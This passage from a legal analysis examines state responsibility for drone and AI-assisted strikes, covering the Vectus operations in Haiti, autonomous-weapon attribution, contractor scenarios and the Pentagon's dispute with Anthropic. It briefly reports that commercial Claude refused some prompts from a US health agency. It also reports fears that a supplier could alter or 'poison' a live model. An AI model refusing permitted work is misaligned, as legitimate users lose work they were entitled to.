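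Even in an armed conflict, the Simon Pelé strike would be hard to defend. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. According to RNDDH, the first drone hit the area set aside for children. A proper inquiry would have to examine what the operators could see on the live video, since they might say they did not know. In August 2026 the UN said it had received no information that the authorities had opened investigations into casualties of security operations, including those involving the company, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). Failing to investigate may be a separate breach by Haiti, whoever was flying the drones.

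### Could other states be responsible?

Vectus is based in the United States and Prince is a prominent supporter of President Trump, but neither fact makes the strikes acts of the United States. The State Department has spent millions of dollars equipping and training Haiti's police. It said in 2025 that it was not paying Prince or his company for any work in Haiti, according to a New York Times article carried by WLRN (2025).

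The firmest link between Vectus and the US government is an export licence. The American chargé d'affaires in Haiti told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export its services there. According to Transparency International, a company seeking such a licence submits a document resembling a contract, which the State Department reviews with the Defense Department. The State Department does not normally authorise combat services, so either it made an exception for Vectus, or the licence covers only support and any contractors who carry out strikes are exceeding it. In a letter published by Senator Kaine's office, senators asked for the department's correspondence with Prince and Vectus.

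The licence probably does not satisfy Article 5, because it lets a private firm sell services abroad and the power the firm then uses is Haiti's. Article 8 is no easier for a claimant to satisfy. According to Common Dreams, a State Department official told Reuters that the United States had no oversight of the group's operations. That lack of oversight is embarrassing as policy, but it helps the United States' legal defence because a government that does not supervise a company is unlikely to control its strikes.

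Article 16 is more promising, because if the strikes are Haiti's acts, the United States is helping another state by supporting the campaign. It would be responsible if it knew the circumstances that made the strikes unlawful and if they would also have been unlawful had the United States carried them out. Knowledge is easier to prove for help given after Türk's warning in October 2025. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the aid must also be given with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, but American officials would say they licensed Vectus to help stop the gangs.

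The link may soon become closer. At the July 2026 hearing, Representative Joaquin Castro questioned officials about Pentagon plans to "formalize" coordination among Vectus, the Haitian task force and the Gang Suppression Force, an international force authorised by the UN Security Council. Gorkowski co-leads the Pentagon team working on that force, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Confronting Haiti's Terrorist Gangs*. A UN spokesman told PassBlue (2026) in March that UN bodies in Haiti did not coordinate with private security providers. He also said the force was not a UN entity, so the Pentagon's plan would not contradict his statement.

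"Coordination" could mean very different things, and the legal result would depend on what American officials actually did:

| What American officials do | Likely result for the United States |
|---|---|
| License the company and leave it alone | The strikes are not American acts, and unlawful aid is hard to prove |
| Share schedules so that the forces do not hit each other | No responsibility for the strikes |
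| Tell the task force where a gang leader is, and a drone then kills him | Possible responsibility for knowingly assisting Haiti |
| Choose a target and tell a Vectus pilot to strike it | The strike is an American act, and may be Haiti's as well |

Il Post reports that Salvadoran troops reached Haiti at the end of October 2026, that they have explosive drones of their own, and that three of them died while handling one. The troops are an organ of El Salvador, so their strikes are its acts unless it has placed them under Haiti's exclusive direction. El Salvador is not responsible for Vectus's strikes merely because Salvadorans work for the company, since nationality is not a ground of attribution.

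A second drone force makes claims harder. Before October, a family in Port-au-Prince might not have known whether a contractor or a police officer had flown the drone, but Haiti was probably responsible either way. Now the pilot may also be a foreign soldier, so the family has to find out whose drone it was before it knows which state is responsible.

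## Does attribution break down when a machine chooses the target?

In Haiti, a pilot sees each target through the drone's camera, so a lawyer can start with that pilot when attributing a strike. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, there is no such pilot. The International Law Commission requires human conduct, so lawyers have to look for it elsewhere, and they disagree about whether there is always enough to attribute the strike.

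### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that the Commission's words for those who act for a state, such as persons, groups, organs and entities, all refer to people or to bodies made up of people. She concludes that a state can be responsible only if there was human conduct, and argues that this conduct must also have caused the breach or helped to cause it. On her account, if the soldier at the console had no real influence on what the system did, a lawyer must look for someone else's conduct.

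She tests this on four kinds of system. The simplest is a tool that the operator can check, as when a soldier uses object-recognition software as a vision aid, also sees the target directly, and fires. The soldier's act is the state's act under Article 4.

By contrast, an air defence battery in automatic mode, once activated, identifies incoming threats and fires at them within set limits. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has little time or information, so Boutin gives this power no weight. She relies instead on the decisions to deploy the system and set its limits. Military or political officials make those decisions, and they are state organs too.

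In the third scenario, software recommends targets and a person formally decides whether to attack. In practice, the software may work too fast and at too large a scale for the person to check, and people tend to accept its suggestions. Boutin would let a court rely on the conduct of either the operator or the officials who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator really had.

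In Boutin's fourth scenario, which is speculative, future systems act so independently that their link to any human conduct is too weak to support attribution. She suggests that a court could then use Article 8 to treat the system itself as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its control. She finds this troubling because it treats a machine as a subject with some agency of its own, which would support claims that AI systems should have legal personality. She would rather states kept humans in a position where the problem does not arise.

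Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, because the relevant human conduct "may be relocated from operators to decision-makers". This argument is convincing for an army. The operator, the commander, the procurement officer and the minister are all state organs, so moving responsibility up the chain never takes it outside the state. The argument is less convincing if some people in the chain are employees of a private company.

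### Does human conduct have to cause the harm?

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result more directly. She imagines a state, Alpha, with a military base near the front line in a foreign country. A gun system guards the base. The system identifies people as threats if they carry weapons, come within a defined perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One night an armed group attacks a nearby village. The villagers flee towards the base carrying machetes for protection and ignore its lights and audio warnings.

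In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check the group, they confirm that it looks hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Pacholska holds that the second attack is attributable to Alpha because the commander who put the system into use is an organ of that state. Attribution does not require proof of a causal link between the commander's physical act and the deaths.

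Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) uses this point to object to Boutin, calling her reliance on causation a fundamental error. The Commission's commentary gives the objection good support, since it bases attribution on criteria set by international law and distinguishes these from a mere causal link. For example, a soldier's official act is attributable to the state whether or not it has any effect.

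Boutin could reply that she is asking which human act there is to attribute, and that a soldier who merely sits beside a machine may not have done anything relevant. A claimant who avoids causation at the attribution stage will still face it when asking for compensation, because Article 31 obliges a state to repair the injury that its wrongful act caused.

The dispute changes little for weapons that armed forces use today, since both accounts attribute strikes with them to the state. They differ mainly on the fourth scenario. Verfassungsblog describes Boutin as absolving the state there, which overlooks her suggestion about Article 8, but she does treat attribution in that scenario as a real difficulty. Pacholska considers the decision to field the system enough for attribution even then.

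Even where fielding the weapon is enough to attribute its use to the state, the machine's choice of target makes a breach harder to prove. The breach is obvious if a soldier knowingly aims at a family car, but if the state's act was to release a weapon that later selected the car, the claimant has to show that the release itself broke a rule, for example because the commander could not expect the weapon to hit only lawful targets.

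The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* is more pessimistic. It describes an accountability gap in which existing law fails to attribute responsibility for violations by autonomous systems, because opaque algorithms and unpredictable adaptation make it hard to prove that developers, commanders or users acted with intent or negligence.

The worry that attribution breaks down when a machine chooses the target has most force in criminal trials. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard for commanders in the Blaškić case. A commander needed information that put him on notice of crimes, and awareness of some risk was not enough. Knowing what a system could do would probably not meet that test, although the International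 Criminal Court's statute sets a broader one for military commanders, which includes what they "should have known". The state cannot use a commander's acquittal as a defence, but the same problem would arise for the state under rules that themselves require intent.

### Could the machine itself be the state's agent?

Some lawyers want to attribute the machine's conduct directly to the state. Pacholska argues that this is fairer to commanders. A system may pass its legal review and still malfunction when a commander uses it in conditions like those of its tests. If the state is responsible only through the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander may face disciplinary or criminal charges for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

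Pacholska proposes reading Article 4 as if it covered "organs or agents". In a 1949 advisory opinion on injuries to United Nations staff, the International Court of Justice defined an agent broadly as any person through whom an organisation acts. She argues that nothing in this definition prevents extending it to objects. On this reading, a state would be responsible for an autonomous system much as it is for a soldier.

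She presents the idea as a proposal for new law and limits it to weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. This class is much narrower than autonomous weapons in the usual sense, and in 2022 she wrote that no such weapons existed. The Court was defining a "person", so applying the word to a gun system would need more than the absence of a prohibition.

According to Verfassungsblog, Jaemin Lee argues that the terms "organ" and "entity" in Articles 4 and 5 could include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Both articles mention an "entity", and states may designate their own organs. Verfassungsblog replies that each term serves to identify the human beings behind the conduct.

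*Treaty-Following AI* makes the fullest case for attributing the acts of AI agents to states. It proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Two governments might agree that their agents will never attack each other's power grids. If an agent's acts did not count as its government's, the agent could attack the other country's grid without its government breaking the treaty.

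The article considers giving agents legal personality, in international or domestic law, but prefers to treat them as entities without personality whose conduct is attributable to the state that deploys them. International personality would separate agents from their states, which is the opposite of what such a treaty needs. Several arguments support the simpler approach:

- The Commission requires "some" human action or omission, which need not make up the whole act. Someone nearly always configures, prompts and deploys an agent.
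- An agent that runs on a state's computing power cannot operate without it, which arguably satisfies the test of complete dependence.
- A state that instructs an agent and can halt it in the middle of a task arguably has effective control of the operation.
- States could agree in the treaty to adopt their agents' conduct as their own under Article 11, though it is unclear whether a state can do this in advance.

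*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state can still control an agent that has just ignored its instructions, despite the obvious tension in saying so. The paper compares agents with militias. A state restrains a militia by threatening to withdraw support, but it can stop an agent directly by shutting it down.

This comparison has some merit, but the International Court of Justice might not accept it. In the Nicaragua case, unused power over the contras did not count as control, and an unused off switch is also unused power. A claimant's stronger argument is that the state gave the agent its task. In most cases the claimant would not need any of these arguments, because the officials who run the agent are state organs and their own decisions are attributable to the state under Article 4.

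*Treaty-Following AI* mostly leaves aside agents that private companies deploy. Its reasoning would tie such agents to the company rather than the state. If an agent runs on a company's servers, takes instructions from its staff and stops when they stop it, the agent depends on the company and the company controls it. A claimant would still have to connect the company to the state.

### Putting a company between the state and the weapon

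Malik and colleagues, who write about cyber weapons, warn against using Article 8 when a military command fields an autonomous system. Article 4 already settles attribution in that case, and a demanding test of control would only make the claim harder to establish. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that Article 8 applies only when the system is deployed through someone outside the state. Using a private contractor therefore changes the legal question much more than using an autonomous weapon does.

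The following case is hypothetical. A state is fighting a rebel group and hires a company to work along a road that the rebels use for supplies. The company's staff release autonomous drones, which search the road and attack vehicles that match a stored profile. Over 20 nights the drones attack 40 vehicles. Thirty-eight belong to the rebels and are lawful targets. The other two are civilian:

- A farmer's pick-up truck is carrying irrigation pipes. It matches the profile, which describes pick-ups with a long metal object mounted on the back, because rebel trucks carry machine guns there.
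- A minibus does not match the profile, but the software misclassifies it after an update that the company installed that afternoon.

No person saw either vehicle before the strike. Three versions of the contract differ in who made the choices:

- **Detailed contract:** the ministry sets the area (a 30-kilometre stretch of road), the hours (10 p.m. to 4 a.m.) and the target profile.
- **Delegated contract:** the ministry orders drone attacks on rebel supply vehicles, and the company sets the area, hours and profile.
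- **Open-ended contract:** the ministry asks the company to "secure the road" and does not mention drones or attacks.

Article 5 applies in nearly the same way to the detailed and delegated contracts. If national law allowed the ministry to make the contract, the company has received the power to attack people and vehicles in wartime, which is almost certainly governmental authority. Under the delegated contract the company set the profile itself, but Article 5 also covers bodies that use their own discretion, according to the Commission's commentary. Both civilian strikes are then the state's acts. This includes the strike on the minibus, which was outside the profile, because Article 7 attributes conduct that exceeds instructions.

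Attribution is more doubtful under the open-ended contract, because the ministry can argue it had only patrols and checkpoints in mind. That argument is weaker if officials supplied the drones, approved their import or knew from the first week how the company was working.

The contracts differ more sharply under Article 8. Under the detailed contract, the ministry told the company to attack vehicles of a certain appearance, on a certain road, at certain hours. The farmer's truck had that appearance, so the attack on it is what the ministry asked for, whereas the contras' abuses went beyond the targets that American advisers had helped to select.

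The use of a machine may strengthen this claim. A human pilot with the same profile might have looked more closely and noticed the pipes, or might have fired out of malice. In either case, the outcome would have depended on the pilot's judgment as well as the ministry's. A drone that applies the profile as written adds no judgment of its own. This reasoning is weaker if the software learned its own criteria from data and neither the ministry nor the company can explain them.

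The attack on the minibus is harder to attribute to the state under Article 8, even with the detailed contract. The ministry can say that it told the company to attack something else. A claimant would answer that the mistake was incidental to the mission, or that officials had effective control of the operation, for instance because they approved each night's flights.

Under the delegated contract, the ministry ordered attacks on rebels, but the company produced a profile that could not distinguish a pipe from a gun. The ministry can rely on the Commission's general view of lawful instructions carried out unlawfully, but a claimant can again argue that the strikes were incidental to the mission.

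The Court's test also requires control over each operation, and it is unclear whether an operation here is each of the 40 strikes, each of the 20 nightly releases, or the whole campaign. The nightly release seems the most sensible unit, because it is the last point at which a person made a decision. An official who approved a release would then arguably have controlled everything the drones did that night, while one who only read a monthly invoice would not have.

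Article 8 helps least with the open-ended contract, because the ministry may truthfully say that it did not order any attack. Zigane sees a similar problem of proof when armed groups use AI weapons and argues that the Tadić test suits such cases better. If that test applies to companies, it would help with the delegated contract when the ministry also coordinated or helped plan the campaign. It would not help with the open-ended contract if the ministry paid but took no part in the campaign.

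| Ground | Detailed contract | Delegated contract | Open-ended contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, both vehicles | Probably met, if the law allowed the contract | Probably met, if the law allowed the contract | Doubtful |
| Article 8, farmer's truck | Strong claim, because the ministry wrote the profile | Arguable | Weak |
| Article 8, minibus | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker | Weak |

A ministry that limits the area and hours of an operation in writing therefore creates the best evidence against its own state that it instructed the company, while a ministry that only asks for a secure road leaves little evidence. This rewards the less careful ministry. Claimants may also never see the contract or the drones' logs.

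The careful ministry's limits on area, hours and targets do help it, because they are evidence that it tried to protect civilians. That matters when a court asks whether the strikes broke any rule. If a claimant succeeds in attributing the strikes under the open-ended contract to the state, for example through Article 5, the ministry that signed that contract has no such evidence.

The detailed contract may also expose the ministry to a claim that does not depend on attributing the company's conduct to the state. The duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and officials who fix the place, the hours and the target profile have arguably planned it. Those officials are state organs, so if they approved a profile that farm vehicles would obviously match, the state itself is in breach, even though the company is a separate legal person.

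### When a mistaken strike breaks no rule

Attributing the two strikes to the state does not make them unlawful. The principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians, but Pacholska argues that an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake about the target does not violate it. She cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but did not find that unlawful conduct was the cause. She also relies on a 2017 ruling of the High Court in London about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and on the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

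She admits that this support is modest. Other scholars read the rule as objective, so that attacking a civilian is a breach however reasonable the mistake. Governments often compensate victims without admitting liability, which some writers treat as a sign that such mistakes are lawful. Pacholska rejects that argument because governments pay for obvious violations in the same way.

In her view, the attack on the villagers in the first version of her story was lawful if the commander could not feasibly have done more to check. The attack in the second version was unlawful because more checks were plainly possible and nobody made them. A human who fired without making those checks would have committed the same breach.

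This distinction also applies on the road. If a drone can circle above a truck for several minutes with a working video link, the company's staff could have looked at the target before the drone attacked. If the rebels are jamming the link, or the truck is about to disappear into a town, looking may not be feasible, though the staff could still decide not to fly. A system that defends a ship against missiles has only seconds, so requiring staff to look first would make little sense there.

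Two errors in 40 attacks is an error rate of 5 per cent, but the rate doesn't decide whether either strike was unlawful. It is more useful to compare it with what the people in charge had reason to expect:

- If trials had shown one wrong identification in 200, 40 attacks would produce an average of 0.2 errors. The first civilian death would then be a warning that conditions on the road differed from those in the trials.
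- If trials had shown one in 20, two errors in 40 attacks were exactly what the ministry and the company should have expected. They could not call the deaths unforeseen.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Using a weapon with a known error rate can still be lawful, since human pilots also misidentify targets. But if a person watching the video could have halved the errors, and the company left that person out to save money, the mistakes would be hard to defend as reasonable.

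The timing of each error also matters. If the farmer's truck was the twelfth vehicle attacked and the company had tested the profile properly, the strike might be a reasonable mistake. A second strike on a farm truck would not be reasonable if the staff had learned the next morning what they had hit and used the same profile for the remaining 28 attacks.

The minibus case depends on how the staff handled the software update. If they installed it and released the drones the same night without testing it, a court would examine their carelessness as the relevant human conduct. Under the detailed or delegated contract, Article 5 would probably attribute that carelessness to the state, which would also make it difficult for the state to plead force majeure.

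### Can a company without human staff act for a state?

In the road case, the company's staff wrote or loaded the profile, installed the update and released the drones. An AI-run company might have no such staff, and AI agents could negotiate with the ministry, choose the profile, launch the drones and send the invoice. The rules on attribution have not been tested on such a company, and the work on AI agents described above mainly concerns agents that states run themselves.

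The company would probably still be an "entity" under Article 5. It is a legal person because a state registered it, and registration does not depend on how many people it employs. A human would usually be connected to the company as well. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Article 8 refers more narrowly to "a person or group of persons", but the Commission's commentary on it also mentions entities, as *Treaty-Following AI* notes, citing the scholar Samuli Haataja.

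The company's conduct would be harder to identify. An entity normally acts through its people, but nobody in this one is doing anything. On a loose reading of the Commission's "some action or omission by a human being", it might be enough that a founder set up the company and gave its agents access to armed drones. On Boutin's stricter reading, the founder's decision could be too remote from a strike on a minibus many months later.

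Private law offers only limited guidance. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in a July 2026 statement that English private law can generally deal with unintended harm caused by AI. The taskforce left open who is liable when AI agents act autonomously over many steps, or when several AI systems in a supply chain each contribute to the damage. An AI-run military contractor could raise both problems.

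The same work discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated currency trading. The court looked to the knowledge of the person who had programmed the software. A judge could do the same with a contractor's agents, but the programmer might work for a software supplier that has never dealt with the state.

Under the detailed contract, the absence of staff could help a claimant. The official who gives an area, hours and a target profile to a company with no employees does nearly what an officer does when activating an autonomous weapon. No employee could have disobeyed the order or acted on a private motive. A court could treat the company as part of the equipment and attribute the official's decision to the state under Article 4, without deciding whether software can be a person.

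The open-ended contract would leave much less to attribute. The official asked for a secure road, and the agents decided that this meant drones, wrote the profile and attacked. If the law requires human conduct, the only relevant conduct is that of the official who signed the contract and whoever set up the company. Lawyers who see a gap could cite this case as their clearest example. Those who think the law suffices would answer that hiring an armed company without asking how it will use force is itself the conduct of a state organ. A claimant would then have to show which obligation the official breached by signing.

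## Who is responsible when soldiers use a company's AI?

Attribution is much simpler when a company only supplies the software and soldiers decide what to attack. Soldiers are state organs, so their decision to fire is the state's act whether an army laboratory or a start-up wrote the program. The claimant does not have to rely on the supply contract or show that the state controlled the company. Even lawyers who disagree about how much human conduct is needed for attribution can agree on this case, because a soldier chose to attack.

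The supplier has few obligations of its own under the law of armed conflict. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that private businesses are not parties to the Geneva Conventions. A manufacturer as such does not break the law of armed conflict by selling a system that cannot tell civilians from fighters, but a state may break it by attacking with that system. The manufacturer's employees can still be guilty of crimes. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to aid or abet a grave breach of the Conventions, which could include helping with a knowingly disproportionate attack.

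Sari and Evans discuss a training scenario that a British defence laboratory helped to write. A commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system with flawed data on civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The scenario's commentary raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans answer that the commander almost certainly failed in his legal duties. They write that attacking without reassurance about the system's output would be "no better than flipping a coin". He needed either good reason to think the system met the legal standard or a check of its output by his staff.

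### AI in the American operations against Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One of the tools was the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines and analyses military data. Sari and Evans write that it let the United States significantly increase the volume and tempo of its operations in Iran, though they take this from another author and give no figures. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

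Maven also contained Claude, a commercial language model made by the American company Anthropic. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) states that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Pentagon did not finish removing Claude until the autumn of 2026, so Claude was probably running in Maven during the Iran operations, though this does not show that it proposed any particular target there.

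Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues write in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the United States "allegedly" used Claude, inside Palantir's software, in the raid in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro.

If an American officer approved each strike on Iran, each strike was an act of the United States, whether or not Claude was involved. The AI's role would matter to a claimant mainly as evidence of carelessness. If ten officers each spend eight hours a day checking proposed targets, they have 48 minutes for each target when the system proposes 100 a day, but less than five minutes when it proposes 1,000. A faster pace is lawful if the checking keeps up, and the published accounts of the strikes on Iran do not show whether it did.

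### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits for a time, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

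On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results.

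In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other supply chain risk designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

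The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the California ruling blocks the wider bans on the company. In March the Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude. In September officials still had classified work to move off Anthropic's tools (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but by 5 October the department had stopped using them, according to BBC News Mundo.

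Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

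### Do the supplier's terms change the state's responsibility?

Both lawsuits are about American procurement and constitutional law, not about who would be responsible for an unlawful strike. The contract does not affect attribution. If soldiers had used Claude in an autonomous weapon against Anthropic's terms, the strike would still have been an act of the United States, and the company could at most have complained of a breach of contract. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" does not shift responsibility to the supplier either. Officials initially decide what is lawful, and the state is responsible if they are wrong.

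The military's supporters can argue against a company's limits on its AI by saying that the state answers for its strikes, so its officers should decide how to carry them out without the company's permission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, claimed that Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits. Judge Katsas raised the possibility that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

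Anthropic replies that it never sought a say in military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and the company argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy, which was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

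The military can cite one real example of a model refusing work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the military used a different version. Still, a model's training can limit uses that the contract allows.

Dorsey and colleagues doubt that "any lawful use" is much of a safeguard when the government using the system also interprets the law. But they also call Anthropic's limits quite minimal, because they might not rule out AI targeting systems that leave a human nominally in charge. Neither limit would have covered the war crimes risk in the British training scenario.

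A supplier's terms could matter in proving a breach. A commander must take account of reasonably available information, including a supplier's warning that its model is unreliable for a certain use. During the contract negotiations, Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare, based on its training and testing. If the military had then used Claude in a weapon that fired without human approval, a claimant could have cited those emails against a defence of honest and reasonable mistake. If a supplier gives no warnings, a claimant has less evidence, although the state would still have to test the product.

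In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily explain. Officers who switch to another company's model therefore face much the same difficulty in checking its advice.

### Reviewing a weapon the buyer cannot inspect

A state that buys a new weapon may have to review its legality before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

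Article 36 requires the state, not the manufacturer, to review new weapons. A drone developed with private money needs no review until a government decides to buy or adopt it, or perhaps funds the work. By then the design may be nearly finished, and Sari and Evans worry that officials will have to choose between an expensive redesign and a generous reading of the law. Article 36 also concerns only use, so a state may develop or own a system that it could never lawfully use, unless another treaty forbids this.

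Much of the software that armies now buy may need no Article 36 review. Sari and Evans do not regard a system that only advises a commander as a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. They think it could become a method of attack if it nominated targets and other assets struck them with no decision in between. On that view, Claude's intelligence analysis in Maven would probably have needed no review. This view is awkward when an officer approves a system's recommendations in seconds. The officer checks almost nothing, but the system may still avoid review because there is formally a decision before the strike.

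When Article 36 does apply, a buyer who cannot see inside a model has to judge it by its behaviour. The Pentagon's security and performance evaluation of Claude gives some idea of how this works, although it was not an Article 36 review. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model on prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

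If a buyer tests a target-recognition model on 300 labelled images and it makes no mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over 5,000 identifications, that would mean up to about 50 errors. The estimate holds only if the test images resemble the battlefield. A model tested on desert roads in daylight may do much worse in a city at night, or when an enemy tries to deceive it.

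The reviewers then have to decide what error rate the law would allow. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. They argue that governments must settle such questions and tell industry the answers. By their count, British guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

Because Article 36 requires a state to reach a determination, a buyer should not treat secrecy about the model as a reason to skip the review. It can require access to test results and training information as a condition of purchase, restrict the system to the conditions in which it was tested, or refuse to buy it. The same question arises with each new version. Claude models cannot be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, and tests of the old model do not show how the new one will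 behave.

### When supply becomes participation

In 2026 the government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. It later dropped that claim and relied on the risk that the company would supply a "poisoned" update. Altering Claude during an operation would be taking part in its use, while providing an update would be supplying a system. If a company delivers a new model and the military tests and installs it, officers have decided to use it. But if the company's engineers can change a live targeting system without approval, their choices help determine whom the military attacks.

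The law does not draw this line in one place, but the closer the staff come to a particular attack, the harder it is to call them suppliers:

| What the company's staff do | Position |
|---|---|
| Train a model and deliver it for testing | Supply |
| Repair servers or teach soldiers to use the system | Usually supply |
| Send a new model during a campaign, which the military tests first | Supply, if the testing is real |
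| Change a live targeting system on their own authority | Arguably participation |
| Run the system and choose targets | Participation |

A strike is still the state's act when the officer who fires is relying on the company staff's work. The staff's conduct matters when the officer made a reasonable mistake but an engineer was careless. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold for labeling a vehicle hostile from a score of 0.9 to 0.7, and nobody tells the officers. The state could argue that the officers had no reason to doubt the system and that the error was the company's. If officials had asked for more targets and told the engineer to lower the threshold, the change would be the state's act under Article 8. If the contract lawfully gave the company the job of selecting targets, Article 5 would probably cover the change. Otherwise, the claimant would have to show that the military was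 at fault for letting an outsider change the system unchecked.

Sari and Evans suggest that, on a broad reading, even a company whose language model underlies Maven could count as a private military and security company under the Montreux Document. The contracting state would then have to ensure that the company respected the law of armed conflict.

Company staff who are civilians also lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, designing or making weapons does not normally count as direct participation, but passing on tactical intelligence for a particular attack does. An engineer who writes code at head office is therefore normally protected, while a colleague who picks out vehicles for a strike from an operations room may be a lawful target while doing so.

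## Can a state's role be proved in court behind shell companies and contractors?

When a software company's engineer changes a live targeting system, the state's responsibility can depend on whether an official told him to, and both may have reasons to keep quiet. If the company belongs to a chain of firms, evidence of the contract, payments and orders may be in different countries. Chen and colleagues point out that the International Law Commission left rules of evidence out of its Articles, so they come mainly from court practice.

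### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

At the International Court of Justice, a party that asserts a fact must prove it. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Serbia produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia argued that Serbia should therefore have to disprove its link to the killings. The judges disagreed. They also refused Bosnia's requests to obtain the full text, noting that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the Yugoslavia tribunal.

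The judges required stronger proof for more serious charges. They required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

According to Chen and colleagues, scholars usually distinguish four standards of proof. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a fact unless the other side rebuts it. A preponderance of evidence makes a fact more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes it highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, leaves no room for rational doubt. The "fully conclusive" standard comes close to this.

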